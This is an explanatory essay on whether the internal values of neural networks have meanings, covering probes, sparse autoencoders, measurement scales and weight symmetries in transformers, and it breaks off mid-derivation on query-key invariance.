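# Whether the numbers inside neural networks mean anything, and why learned functions are hard to debug

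## What a number means in a written program and in a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. People design the calculation, but a training procedure uses examples to find the millions or billions of numbers it multiplies by. Each run also produces many intermediate numbers, and researchers can record all of them. In the field of interpretability, researchers try to work out what such numbers stand for. In the branch called mechanistic interpretability, they aim to describe how the internal calculation produces the output.

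Debugging is one practical reason to want this. When an ordinary program gives a wrong answer, an engineer can check the intermediate values until one of them is wrong. The same method works on a network only if its intermediate values mean something to the engineer.

### A program for stopping distance

A car that brakes at a constant rate a from a speed v stops after v/a seconds. Its average speed on the way is v/2, so it travels d = v²/(2a). As a program:

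```
v = 20              # speed, metres per second
a = 5               # braking rate, metres per second squared
d = v**2 / (2*a)    # stopping distance, metres
```

The result is 40 metres. Suppose somebody reads the speed off a dashboard in kilometres per hour and enters 72, which is the same speed in another unit. The program runs without crashing and the formula is correct, but it returns 518.4 metres. That looks too large, but the result alone doesn't show whether the mistake is in one of the inputs or in the formula. Anyone who prints v can find the mistake, because v should be in metres per second, and 72 metres per second is 259 km/h.

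The inspection works because v has four properties. It stands for a named quantity, the car's speed when braking starts, and it has a unit. Its precision is known. If the speedometer is good to 1 m/s, the true distance lies between 36.1 and 44.1 metres, so several digits in a printout of 40.0000 carry no information. It also means the same thing on every run, so v never holds a speed for one car and a tyre pressure for the next. In what follows, a value is interpretable if it has all four properties. Other values have only some of them. For example, a thermometer whose markings have rubbed off still shows which of two rooms is warmer, but no longer gives the temperature in degrees. Measurement theorists sort such cases into scale types, according to which changes of unit or zero leave the meaning intact.

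The word "dimension" has two senses. Physical dimension is the kind of quantity a number measures. Speed has the dimension length over time, so v²/a is a length, as a distance should be. If the programmer had typed v/(2a) by mistake, the result would have been a time, and a check of dimensions would have caught the error before the program ran. The same check would miss the 72, because kilometres per hour and metres per second share a dimension and differ only in unit. The other sense is the number of coordinates a quantity has. A car's speed takes one number, while its velocity on a flat map takes two, each a length over a time. In machine-learning papers, a 4,096-dimensional vector is one with 4,096 coordinates, and the term doesn't specify what any coordinate measures.

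### How a network computes

The basic unit of a network is the neuron, which takes a weighted sum of its inputs and passes the result through a simple nonlinear function. *Neuron Interpretation* (Feucht and Bau, 2024) works through a small example. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and the neuron's weights, which training has fixed, are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01. The weighted sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666. The nonlinear function is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so the neuron's value for this input is 0.666. A second neuron with different weights outputs 1.57 for the same inputs. A third has a weighted sum of −3.02, so its output is 0.

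These outputs are activations: they change with every input, while the weights stay put. A whole layer of neurons fits in one formula,

a′ = ReLU(Wa + b),

where a is the list of incoming activations, each row of the table W holds one neuron's weights, and b is a list of constants that training also sets. The next layer takes a′ as its input, and so on to the output. Nothing in this arithmetic gives 0.666 a name or a unit.

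Training does not assign meanings to the numbers inside a network either. Suppose somebody wants a network to learn the stopping-distance formula from records of v, a and d for thousands of cars. The weights start out random. For each car, a loss function measures the error in the output, for instance as the squared difference between the network's distance and the recorded one. Backpropagation then calculates how the loss would change with each weight, and the training program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. After enough repetitions the distances come out nearly right. But the loss depends only on the final distance, and no term in it rewards a neuron for holding v², or for holding anything in metres. Two networks with identical outputs therefore get identical losses, whatever their middle layers compute. A neuron may well come to track v², because v²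 is useful for the task, but no programmer will have put it there and no comment in the code will record it. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (2026) states that networks learn from data without any bias towards features that people can interpret.

Designers assign meanings only to the numbers in a network's input and output layers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) points out that in an image classifier, the input layer holds the red, green and blue values of each pixel, and the output layer holds a probability for each class. A human reader initially knows each number in the layers between only by its position in a list.

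In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares a network's weights to the instructions of a compiled program and its activations to the program's memory. A line such as y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who does not know what x and y are. Compilation usually removes variable names, so a reverse engineer has to work out where each variable begins and ends in memory, and then what it represents. Similarly, a weight describes how an earlier activation affects a later one, so understanding the weight requires understanding both activations. Olah concludes that finding the variables is arguably the central task of mechanistic interpretability.

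### Transformers

Most of the networks in later sections are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token. This vector is the residual stream. According to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, it has hundreds of coordinates in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back:

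h′ = h + Attn(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

So the vector at any depth is a plain sum: the token's starting vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head derives three shorter vectors from every token: a query, a key and a value. The head computes a score by multiplying one token's query by another token's key, coordinate by coordinate, and adding up the products. A function called the softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these to take a weighted sum of the values, multiplies the result by more trained weights, and adds it to the stream of the token whose query was used. In "The lorry braked late because it was full", a head might put a weight of 0.9 on "lorry" when it updates "it". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token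 separately. It is the ordinary kind of layer described above, with a second table of weights after the nonlinear function.

A third step is normalisation. Before an attention or MLP layer uses the stream, the transformer divides the vector by its own size. In the simplest version, (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become (0.6, 0.8), so the layer receives the vector's proportions but not its overall scale. Real versions measure size slightly differently and then rescale each coordinate with trained weights. Interpretability papers often leave normalisation out of their equations. Elhage and colleagues omit it because one can merge it into the neighbouring weights, up to a scaling factor. This is reasonable for tracing which layer affects which, but the scaling factor varies between inputs, so anyone interpreting a magnitude in the stream has to account for it.

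### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that a network is claimed to represent internally. GoogLeNet, an image classifier, has several neurons that respond to floppy ears. According to *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*, these neurons appear to differ in the droopiness, length and surroundings of the ears they respond to. So even a neuron with an obvious label can track a narrower quantity than the label suggests.

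Often a feature does not line up with any single neuron and researchers look instead for a direction, a fixed combination of coordinates. Its intensity is then the length of the activation along that direction: the activation (3, 4) has an intensity of 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). (The linear representation hypothesis, which comes later, is the claim that features in general work like this.)

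Directions also allow a network to store more features than it has coordinates, which is called superposition. For example, two coordinates can hold three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, the reading along its own direction is 1 and the readings along the other two are −0.5, which a ReLU turns into zero, so all three results are exact. When two features are present together at strength 1, each gives a reading of 0.5, half its true value. Superposition therefore works well only if features seldom occur together. It also makes the raw coordinates hard to interpret, since each responds to more than one feature. Neurons that respond to several seemingly unrelated things are called polysemantic, and researchers find them throughout real networks.

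Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, but other explanations are possible. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models. They cite work in which polysemantic neurons arose even though the network had enough neurons to give every feature its own.

The sparse autoencoder is a tool built on the hypothesis. It is a second network, which rewrites each activation h as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary D, with a list of coefficients z that gives the amount of each entry. In the standard form its training minimises

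‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term grows when the sum fails to reproduce the activation. The second term is a constant λ times the total size of the coefficients, and it pushes most of them to zero. For the three-pointed star, a successful autoencoder would find the three directions and rewrite the activation (−1, 1.73) as 2 times the second direction. Researchers then try to name each entry by looking at the inputs that give it the highest coefficients.

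The size of a coefficient, such as the 2, depends partly on a convention. Barez and colleagues explain that designers usually fix the length of every dictionary entry at 1. Otherwise training could halve the coefficients and double the length of the entries, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction. The penalty also shrinks coefficients, so a feature that is plainly present may get too small a value. Several newer variants of the autoencoder exist largely to correct this.

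### Probes and interventions

To use a probe, a researcher first chooses a quantity and then looks for it in a model's activations. For example, to look for a representation of "this text is German", the researcher records the activations on thousands of labelled passages, trains a small model to predict the label from the activations, and tests it on new passages. A linear probe's prediction is w·h + b, where w is a list of trained weights, one for each coordinate of the activation h, and b is a constant.

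High accuracy means little without a comparison, because a probe can memorise its training examples. The usual control is to train the same probe on random labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a result from Voita and Titov in which a probe reached 97.5 per cent accuracy on the real labels and 91.9 per cent on the random ones. These accuracies are hard to tell apart, so Voita and Titov instead compared the amount of data needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations, which was 85 kilobits for the real labels and 470 for the random ones.

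Even a probe that passes such controls shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a small network that adds three digits i, j and k. Its middle layer has three neurons, which hold i + j, i + j + k, and k. The network multiplies these values by 0, 1 and 0 and adds the results to get the output. For the digits 1, 2 and 3, the middle layer holds 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first neuron recovers i + j perfectly, but overwriting that neuron with 1,000 would leave the output at 6. The neuron is like a variable that one line of a program computes and no later line mentions. A text search of source code finds such a variable in seconds, but reading the weights of a large network won't show whether a neuron is used, because a weight is rarely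 exactly zero.

Probing in general has this weakness. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, attributes it to the procedure, because the researcher trains the probe after the model is finished and scores it without using the model's own task. He describes an experiment in which models learned from data where a linguistic property had the same value in every example, so it was useless for their task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' activations.

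To find out whether a network uses an activation, one has to intervene by changing it and seeing what happens to the output. The crudest method is to set the activation to zero. Feucht and Bau describe a scene-classifying network in which removing a single unit associated with snow cut the accuracy for "ski resort" by 9 to 10 per cent. Another method, called steering, adds a multiple of a chosen direction to the activation.

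A more exact test swaps in a value from another run. Suppose a different adding network seems to add x and y first, then z. Geiger and colleagues would run it on 1, 2, 3, but replace the activation thought to hold x + y with the one from a run on 4, 5, 6. If the guess is right, the output must be 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. If the prediction holds for every pair of inputs, the researcher has much better evidence than a probe gives that the activation represents x + y. The test doesn't determine the scale, because a network that stored twice the sum and halved it later would also pass.

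A probe can also be used to change what the network computes. Amnesic probing, published by Elazar and colleagues in 2021, removes the part of the activation that lies along the probe's direction. If the direction is (1, 0), the activation (3, 4) becomes (0, 4), and the rest of the network runs on the changed activation. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) used the method to erase information about singular and plural from a language model's layers, then measured how well the model still made verbs agree. Elazar and colleagues found that a probe's accuracy on a property did not correlate with how much the property mattered to the task.

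Results from removing information can also mislead. If performance does not change, the network may hold a second copy of the information elsewhere, as Barez and colleagues warn. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) reviews earlier findings that removal can leave some of the target information behind and can damage other properties that tend to occur with the target. A drop in performance may then come mostly from that damage.

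## The argument that every intermediate value should be interpretable

An engineer who prints v in the stopping-distance program and sees 72 has found the fault, because she knows what v should hold. Cases like this suggest a general argument about neural networks:

1. To debug a computation, one must be able to say of some intermediate value that it is wrong.
2. To say that, one must know what the value measures, in what unit and how precisely.
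3. The intermediate values of a learned function come with none of this information.

It follows that nobody can debug a learned function in the ordinary way, unless somebody first makes its intermediate values interpretable.

This argument is pieced together from claims made by different authors. Landgrebe and Smith came close to the last premise in 2021, when they wrote that networks are opaque because "there is no inherent meaning to the hidden nodes" (the neurons between input and output). Søgaard quotes the remark in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024).

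The premises require only that one value be recognisably wrong, not that every value have a meaning. An engineer doesn't know beforehand which value will be wrong, which is a reason to want all of them to be interpretable, but a few readable values at regular points could be enough. Suppose a network has 96 layers, one of them is faulty, and the engineer can tell after any layer whether the results so far are correct. She can check after layer 48, then after layer 24 or 72, and keep halving the range until she finds the faulty layer, which takes at most seven checks.

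### What makes a number wrong

A number can be wrong only if it stands for something. If a car is travelling at 72 kilometres per hour, the number 72 is correct as its speed in kilometres per hour but wrong as its speed in metres per second. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) gives three conditions for an activation to stand for something, taken from a 2023 paper by Harding. For an activation to represent that a text is German, it must carry that information, so that a probe can recover it. The network must use the information, so that removing it makes the network worse at its task. The activation must also be able to misrepresent the text. If a researcher copies it from a run on a German text into a run on a French one, the network should become more likely to treat the French text as German.

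The unused i + j in the digit-adding network fails the test of use, so an error there could not explain a wrong answer.

These conditions determine what an activation is about, but not how to interpret its size. If an activation of 3 occurs on German text, an activation of 6 might indicate more German in the text or higher confidence that the text is German. The second premise, that the value must have a unit, concerns how to interpret this size.

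### Scales and meaningful statements

Psychologists had a similar problem with sensations. A committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science spent seven years in the 1930s debating whether anyone could measure how loud a sound seems, and its 19 members ended about as divided as they began. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, replied that to measure is to assign numbers according to a rule, and that different rules produce different kinds of scale. He classified scales by how one could change all their numbers and still have them serve their purpose. The table lists his four types and a fifth, the absolute scale. He added the fifth later, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Measurement in Science*.

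| Scale type | Permitted change to each value x | Example | What the numbers convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | Any one-to-one relabelling | Numbers on football shirts | Same or different |
| Ordinal | Any increasing function | Hardness of minerals | Also order |
| Interval | ax + b, with a positive | Celsius and Fahrenheit | Also ratios of differences |
| Ratio | ax, with a positive | Length, mass, kelvin | Also ratios of values |
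| Absolute | None | Counts, probabilities | Also the number itself |

Temperature shows why the distinctions matter. The ratio of two Celsius temperatures depends on where the scale puts its zero. 60 is twice 30, but in Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 140 and 86, and their ratio is 1.63. In general, replacing x by ax + b turns the ratio x/y into (ax + b)/(ay + b), which depends on b and therefore on the choice of zero. Ratios of differences stay the same, because b cancels in each subtraction and a cancels in the division. For example, a rise from 30 °C to 60 °C is three times a rise from 20 °C to 30 °C, and in Fahrenheit the two rises are 54 and 18 degrees, which also have a ratio of three. On the kelvin scale, whose zero is not arbitrary, an object at 60 °C is 1.10 times as hot as one at 30 °C.

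Measurement theorists generalised this into a rule that a statement about measured quantities is meaningful only if no permitted change of scale alters whether it is true. Luce's *Dimensionally Invariant Numerical Laws Correspond to Meaningful Qualitative Relations* (online 2022) describes this as the usual definition in formal theories. A meaningful statement can still be false, as in an example from Roberts quoted in *Ratios and Meaningfulness in Measurement*. "I weigh more than the elephant in the zoo" is false in every unit of weight, and is therefore meaningful. For an activation, the permitted changes would include any change to the weights that alters the activation but leaves every output the same.

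The rule shows that the second premise is too strong for debugging, because how much we need to know about a value depends on the error we want to catch. The thermometer with the rubbed-off markings has no readable unit, but if it stands higher in the freezer than in the kitchen, it is broken. A value that only labels the input as a cat or a dog can be wrong even though its possible values have no order. We need the unit to catch errors of size, such as the 72.

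In a paper on empirical meaningfulness and dimensional analysis, Dzhafarov argues that the rule excludes less than it seems to, because spelling out the constants that depend on the scale turns any unambiguous statement that fails the rule into one that passes. For example, "60 °C is twice 30 °C" becomes "the first temperature is twice as far above the freezing point of water as the second". That is also true in Fahrenheit, where the distances are 108 and 54 degrees.

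The same approach works for activations. An engineer may learn nothing from the fact that an activation is 40. It is more useful to know that the activation is ten times its average on ordinary text, and this ratio stays the same if someone multiplies the activation by a constant on every input. She can spot such an outlier without knowing what the activation measures. The outlier isn't necessarily an error, though, because the text may be unusual too.

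Precision is a separate requirement. Stevens notes that two scales of the same type can differ in accuracy. For example, a tape measure and a laser both measure length on a ratio scale, but with different accuracy. Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this point to networks, citing Vaintrob's maxim that one can interpret a network only at a given scale of precision. A roughly correct description may be good enough to steer a model but too loose to guarantee how it will behave.

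### Debugging from the outside

A practical objection to the first premise is that engineers fix many faults without looking at any intermediate value. If last month's version of a program worked and today's does not, they can run the versions in between until they find the edit that broke it. Likewise, if a translation network keeps translating "bank" as the side of a river in sentences about money, its developers can collect several thousand such sentences, train the network further on correct translations, and count the errors that remain.

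Institutions also have to judge human experts from the outside, and with less evidence. Søgaard imagines a doctor whose patients with sleep apnoea have all, by chance, had bushy eyebrows. A new patient suspects that his eyebrows influenced the diagnosis, but the doctor may not know whether they did, and her behaviour offers little evidence. If a network made the diagnosis, a tester could submit the same patient's record a thousand times, changing only the eyebrows.

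This method depends on knowing what to vary, and the number of combinations soon becomes too large to test. For the stopping-distance program, 100 speeds and 100 braking rates make 10,000 tests. A program with 20 such inputs would need 10⁴⁰. Olah argues that every approach to interpretability has to overcome this growth, known as the curse of dimensionality. He says that realistic inputs alone also vary in very many ways, since an arbitrary object could enter any photograph from any side. Programmers understand ordinary programs over enormous input spaces because the code is a short description of what happens in every case. A network's weights are also a finite description, though a long one, and Olah hopes people can learn to read it.

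Retraining also may not show developers what caused a fault. An engineer who traces a fault in ordinary code to one edit can read the edited lines and see the mistake. Søgaard calls a network training-opaque when experts cannot say, on inspection, how its weights resulted from its training data, and he argues that networks normally are. Training proceeds in small batches, and what the network learns from a batch depends on its state after earlier batches. Two copies of the same untrained network, trained on the same examples in a different order, will be influenced by different examples. So the developers of the translation network may correct "bank" without learning which examples caused the mistake or what else the new sentences have changed.

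The first premise therefore holds for debugging in the narrow sense of finding a fault inside a computation, but not in the broad sense of making a failure go away. The difference matters most for inputs that nobody has tested. Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare a network known only by its outputs to an oracle. People may trust it because it has usually been right, but they cannot check the reasons for any particular answer.

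### Values with a specification and no name

Well-tested numerical programs are full of values that correspond to nothing in everyday life. The fast Fourier transform, which finds the frequencies in a signal, is a standard example. Given four samples x₀ to x₃, it first computes

x₀ + x₂, x₀ − x₂, x₁ + x₃ and x₁ − x₃.

For the samples 1, 2, 3 and 4, these are 4, −2, 6 and −2. The program then combines them into the four results

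4 + 6 = 10, −2 − i(−2) = −2 + 2i, 4 − 6 = −2 and −2 + i(−2) = −2 − 2i,

where i is the square root of −1. There is no common word for x₁ − x₃. Yet a programmer who found −3 in its place would know at once that it was wrong, because the algorithm defines the value and a short proof shows that values defined this way lead to the correct frequencies. The value even has a unit: if the samples are voltages, it is in volts.

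Solving simultaneous equations gives a less tidy case. Programs often begin by splitting the table of coefficients into two triangular factors:

```
| 2  1 |     | 1  0 |   | 2  1 |
| 6  8 |  =  | 3  1 | × | 0  5 |
```

The 5 appears nowhere in the original problem. If the program swaps the two equations first, which many programs do to limit rounding errors, the number in that corner becomes −5/3, and the solution stays the same. So the 5 is correct only for a particular order of the equations. A programmer can still check that the two factors multiply back to the original table (3 × 1 + 1 × 5 is 8). If they don't, there is an error, even if no single number in the factors looks wrong.

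These examples call for amending the argument to say that each value needs a specification. A specification states what the value should be or how it should fit with other values, and it is fixed independently of the run. A name and a unit are a common way to supply one, and the definitions in a proof are another.

Every neuron in a network also has an exact definition. Its value should be the ReLU of a certain weighted sum, and one can check that it is. This check would detect a faulty chip but not a fault in what the network learned, because it succeeds even when the network mistakes a dog for a cat. The definitions in the Fourier transform are useful for debugging because a proof connects them to the purpose of the program. For a typical trained network, nobody has such a proof, and the only stated purpose is a low loss on the training examples. The amended premise is more accurate than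 the original, but it doesn't make networks easier to debug.

### Meanings that nobody assigned

According to the last premise, learned values come without a meaning. They may still have one that researchers can find, as reverse engineers do with the variables of a compiled program. Olah explains that this is possible because a variable's meaning ultimately comes from how the program uses it, and its name only records that meaning. If a program squares a number, divides the square by twice another number, and compares the result with the distance to an obstacle, a reader can guess that the first number is a speed.

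Variables in an ordinary program are also fairly easy to tell apart in memory, because processors work on whole bytes and most bytes hold one thing. Olah sees a rough counterpart in neural networks, where functions such as the ReLU act on each neuron separately and so encourage features to line up with single neurons. This fails for polysemantic neurons, which he compares to a program with a strange memory layout. He thinks coherent variables matter even more than modules, and that a program without coherent variables would be far harder to read than one written as a single giant function.

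A reverse engineer knows that there is something to recover from a compiled program, because its author thought in variables. The comparison is imperfect because nobody can be sure that the same is true of a network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi therefore treat features as hypothetical entities that researchers posit and then try to discover, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

It is also hard to say what would count as discovering a feature. Olah prefers to define features as the independent units that a representation can be decomposed into, but admits that this is vague. He also considers defining them as meaningful properties that people can put into words, but this excludes any that people do not understand. Counting any function of the input is too generous, because a detector for "car or cat" would then be as good a feature as a detector for cars.

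Even when researchers find a convincing meaning for an activation, they learn less than they would from a meaning a programmer had assigned. Suppose they find an activation that is high on German text and low on English and French, and they label it "German". Then it is high on a Dutch text. The network may have made a mistake, or the activation may always have stood for a wider group of languages, in which case the label is wrong. In the stopping-distance program, the comment "speed, metres per second" records what the programmer intended the number to be, so a number that doesn't match is a mistake. Researchers have no such record for the activation, so they have to collect more cases and check how later layers use it.

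An explanation can also match every output and still describe the wrong intermediate values. One program might compute the stopping distance as v² divided by 2a, which for the car in the earlier example is 400 divided by 10. Another might multiply the average speed v/2 by the braking time v/a, which is 10 times 4. Both return 40 metres, and they agree on all other inputs too. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it reproduces a network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate values also match the network's. An engineer looking for a fault needs the second kind, because otherwise she might search for v² in a network that multiplies v/2 by v/a and never computes v².

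Søgaard disagrees with a different part of the argument. He thinks the lack of assigned meanings is not what makes networks opaque. He calls a model inference-opaque if experts cannot say, on inspection, why in general it gives the outputs it does, and considers five suspected causes: size, continuous values, nonlinearity, values without assigned meanings, and training in batches. He tests each one by adding it to a model that everyone regards as transparent, such as a small decision tree, and seeing whether the model becomes opaque. Nonlinearity does not make such a model opaque. For example, suppose a function replaces x with 3x + 4 if x is above 30, then multiplies the result by 4 and adds 3 if the result is above 15. An input of 40 becomes 124 and then 499. The 124 has no assigned meaning, but the calculation is easy to follow.

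On values without assigned meanings, he argues that people combine variables all the time. For example, mass is the product of volume and density, and a small decision tree with a branch for mass is as clear as one without it. If a combination involves too many variables to grasp, the problem is the number of variables. He concludes that size is the only one of the five that is enough by itself to make a model inference-opaque, and he hypothesizes that no small model is inference-opaque.

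The example of mass is an easy case, because physicists already have the concept and a unit for it. More importantly, someone can follow a calculation without being able to tell whether it contains a fault. In the two-step function, one can explain exactly how 40 leads to 499, but whether 124 is a mistake depends on what the first step was for. So Søgaard may well be right about opacity, but that would not refute the argument about debugging. His analysis does add a difficulty that the argument leaves out. Even if each of a billion values had a correct name and unit, no engineer could read them all, and she would still need a way to decide where to look.

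### Whether there is always a meaning to find

Researchers who look for meanings in networks assume that enough exist and that people can understand them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call this assumption the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In its strong version, people can understand everything important to the behaviour of a system such as a neural network, given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version is limited to most of the important behaviour. The opposite possibility is that networks rely heavily on what Ayonrinde and Jaburi call alien concepts, which affect the output but which nobody could translate into human terms.

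They describe the weak version as a precondition for mechanistic interpretability, but acknowledge that they offer no argument that it is true. They also leave defining the class of systems it covers to future work. Even if every network had an intelligible explanation, people might not be able to find it.

Stephen Wolfram is much more pessimistic in *What's Really Going On in Machine Learning?* (2024). He believes that training usually selects complicated computations that happen to give the right results, with no identifiable mechanism behind them. His evidence comes from very simple systems, which are easier to draw than real networks. One is a grid of black and white cells, where each cell's color depends on the cells above it and on which of two rules applies at that position. The goal is to choose the rules so that a pattern grows from a single black cell and dies out after exactly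 50 steps. Training switches the rule at one random position and keeps the change unless it makes the result worse.

Different runs reached the goal with different patterns, most of which looked like intricate behaviour that happened to last 50 steps. Wolfram notes that a person could easily build a simple solution by placing the second rule at one well-chosen position, but the random procedure usually misses it. He also trained small neural networks, with about 100 weights, to compute a function of one variable. He plotted every intermediate value in a sparsely connected version against the input, and found that the plots did little to explain how the network worked.

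Wolfram explains these results by computational irreducibility. A process is computationally irreducible if the only way to find its outcome is to carry out every step. If trained networks are like this, one can record every intermediate value and still have no explanation shorter than the record itself. He thinks forcing training to produce understandable mechanisms would cut it off from the computations that make it powerful.

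Wolfram's small networks are evidence against Søgaard's hypothesis that no small model is opaque, unless 100 weights count as large. They are weaker evidence about large networks. Wolfram judges mostly by looking at plots, and a mechanism can be present without being visible in a plot. His 50-step task also has no regularities for an intermediate value to represent, whereas photographs and sentences have many. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can do well on new data only to the extent that it has learned such regularities, and they cite studies in which researchers recovered an algorithm from a trained network. They accept that other networks may have memorised answers or may rely on unreliable shortcuts.

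Wolfram concedes that every irreducible process contains pockets of reducibility, where a simple description works, as the gas laws do despite the chaotic motion of the molecules. He doubts only that the pockets in a network will be the parts people care about. Both his view and the weak form of explanatory optimism allow for meaningful values in some parts of a network and none in others. They differ over how much of the important behaviour the meaningful parts account for, which nobody can work out without examining actual networks.

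## Which internal values are fixed by what the network computes

Two networks can give the same output for every input even if their internal values differ. Suppose network A computes 2·relu(3x) and network B computes 0.5·relu(12x), each with a single neuron. Their outputs are equal for every x. At x = 1, both output 6, but the neuron's value is 3 in network A and 12 in network B. That value depends partly on the function the network computes and partly on an arbitrary split of scale between the weights before and after the neuron.

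To tell which internal values are fixed by what the network computes, one can apply the measurement theorists' test for meaningful statements, treating every change to the weights that leaves all outputs the same as a permitted change of scale. Researchers call these changes symmetries or, borrowing from physics, gauge freedoms. Different parts of a network allow different changes, so which statements about a number are meaningful depends on where in the network it is.

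### Neurons

For any positive constant c, relu(cz) = c·relu(z), because multiplying z by c doesn't change its sign. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and its added constant by c, and dividing its outgoing weights by c, therefore leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The constant must be positive because the identity fails for negative numbers such as −1: relu(−3) is 0, whereas −relu(3) is −3. A ReLU neuron's value is on a ratio scale, like a length with no agreed unit. Zero stays zero under rescaling, and a value that is twice as high on one photograph as on another stays twice as high. But rescaling can change which of two neurons has the higher value, because each neuron has its own c.

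Other nonlinear functions allow other changes. The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU, turns 1 into 0.84 and 2 into 1.95. Doubling the input more than doubles the output, so rescaling a GELU neuron in this way would change what the network computes. The tanh function is symmetric about zero, so it allows a change of sign instead. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) cites a 1992 proof by Sussmann that, in tanh networks with one hidden layer and no redundant neurons, the only changes that preserve the function are changes of sign and reorderings of the neurons.

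If the activation function acts on each neuron separately, the neurons in a layer can be reordered without changing what the network computes. When two neurons swap places and take their incoming and outgoing weights with them, the next layer adds up the same products in a different order. A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 possible orders. A neuron's position in its layer is therefore a label on a nominal scale. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026) lists the same kind of reordering for complete attention heads.

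Some changes to a network's weights leave its output the same only when the weights have particular values. For example, if two neurons always compute the same value, changing their outgoing weights doesn't affect the output as long as the sum of those weights stays the same. Suppose both neurons hold 5 and their outgoing weights are 1 and 3, so together they contribute 20. Weights of −6 and 10 would also give 20. The network's output therefore doesn't determine how much either neuron contributes on its own, or even whether that contribution is positive or negative.

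Different neurons usually can't be mixed together without changing what the network computes. Suppose the weighted sums of two neurons are 1 and −1, so that the ReLU gives 1 and 0. Replacing the first sum with the total of both, which is 0, makes the ReLU give 0 and 0, and no later weights can recover the 1. Without the ReLU, the next layer could recover it by subtracting −1 from 0. An arbitrary invertible change of coordinates therefore works only where no elementwise nonlinearity comes between the change and its reversal. *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) describes an automatic search for changes that preserve a network's function. The search recovered examples of such mixing in a purely linear network and of positive rescalings in a ReLU network. The paper also covers data-dependent changes, which preserve the outputs on a given set of inputs.

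### The residual stream

Layers only add to the residual stream, so no elementwise nonlinearity acts on it directly. The main restriction comes from normalisation. RMSNorm, which Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use, divides the stream by the root mean square of its d coordinates:

RMSNorm(h) = h / (‖h‖/√d).

A rotation R doesn't change the length of a vector, so rotating before RMSNorm gives the same result as rotating after it: RMSNorm(Rh) = R·RMSNorm(h).

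Suppose the stream is (3, 4), which has length 5. If we ignore the constant √d, normalisation turns it into (0.6, 0.8). A neuron with weights (2, 1) then outputs 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. If we rotate the stream so that (3, 4) becomes (5, 0), it normalises to (1, 0). The same rotation turns the weights into (2, −1), so the neuron still outputs 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. The second coordinate of the stream has changed from 4 to 0 without affecting anything downstream.

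*ARO* (Gong, Zazo and colleagues, 2026) writes out the changes for a whole transformer, following a theorem from research on compressing models. R rotates the starting vector of every token. Every table of weights that reads from the stream changes from W to WRᵀ, which reverses the rotation, and every table that writes to the stream changes from W to RW. All layers have to share one rotation because the transformer adds their outputs. Gong and colleagues found that the predictions of a small, randomly initialised transformer stayed essentially the same when all tables shared a rotation, but changed significantly when each table had its own.

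The stream also has no fixed unit, because if everything added to it is multiplied by the same positive constant, normalisation divides that constant out. (This is only nearly exact, since real implementations add a tiny number to the divisor to avoid dividing by zero.) A stream vector can therefore be described meaningfully only by its angle to another stream vector and the ratio of their lengths.

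After dividing, a real RMSNorm multiplies each coordinate by its own trained gain, and a rotation would mix coordinates that have different gains. First absorbing the gains into the weights that read the stream makes the rotation exact, and this step also preserves the function. For example, if the second coordinate has a gain of 3, the weights (2, 1) become (2, 3) and the gain becomes 1.

Sweeney proves that if the gains stay where they are, one can still reorder the coordinates and flip the sign of any of them, but can no longer rotate them in general. The proof assumes that no two coordinates have the same gains in every normalisation step, and he found no such pair in five public models. LayerNorm, an older method, subtracts the average of the coordinates before dividing. Flipping a single sign would change the average, so LayerNorm allows only reorderings and a flip of all the signs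 at once.

Sweeney checked this on seven models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The permitted changes moved the logits (the scores from which a model calculates its probabilities) by at most 0.00013, which is rounding error. When he flipped individual signs in GPT-2, which uses LayerNorm, the discrepancy was 105.8. Because of the permitted changes, coordinate 17 of one model can be minus coordinate 203 of another that computes the same function. An intervention that adds 2 to the first would have to subtract 2 from the second to have the same effect.

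### Queries, keys and values

An attention head computes a score from the dot product of a query q and a key k. Multiply every query by an invertible matrix Λ and every key by the inverse of its transpose, Λ⁻ᵀ. The new score is

(Λq)ᵀ(Λ⁻ᵀk) = qᵀΛᵀΛ⁻ᵀk = qᵀk,

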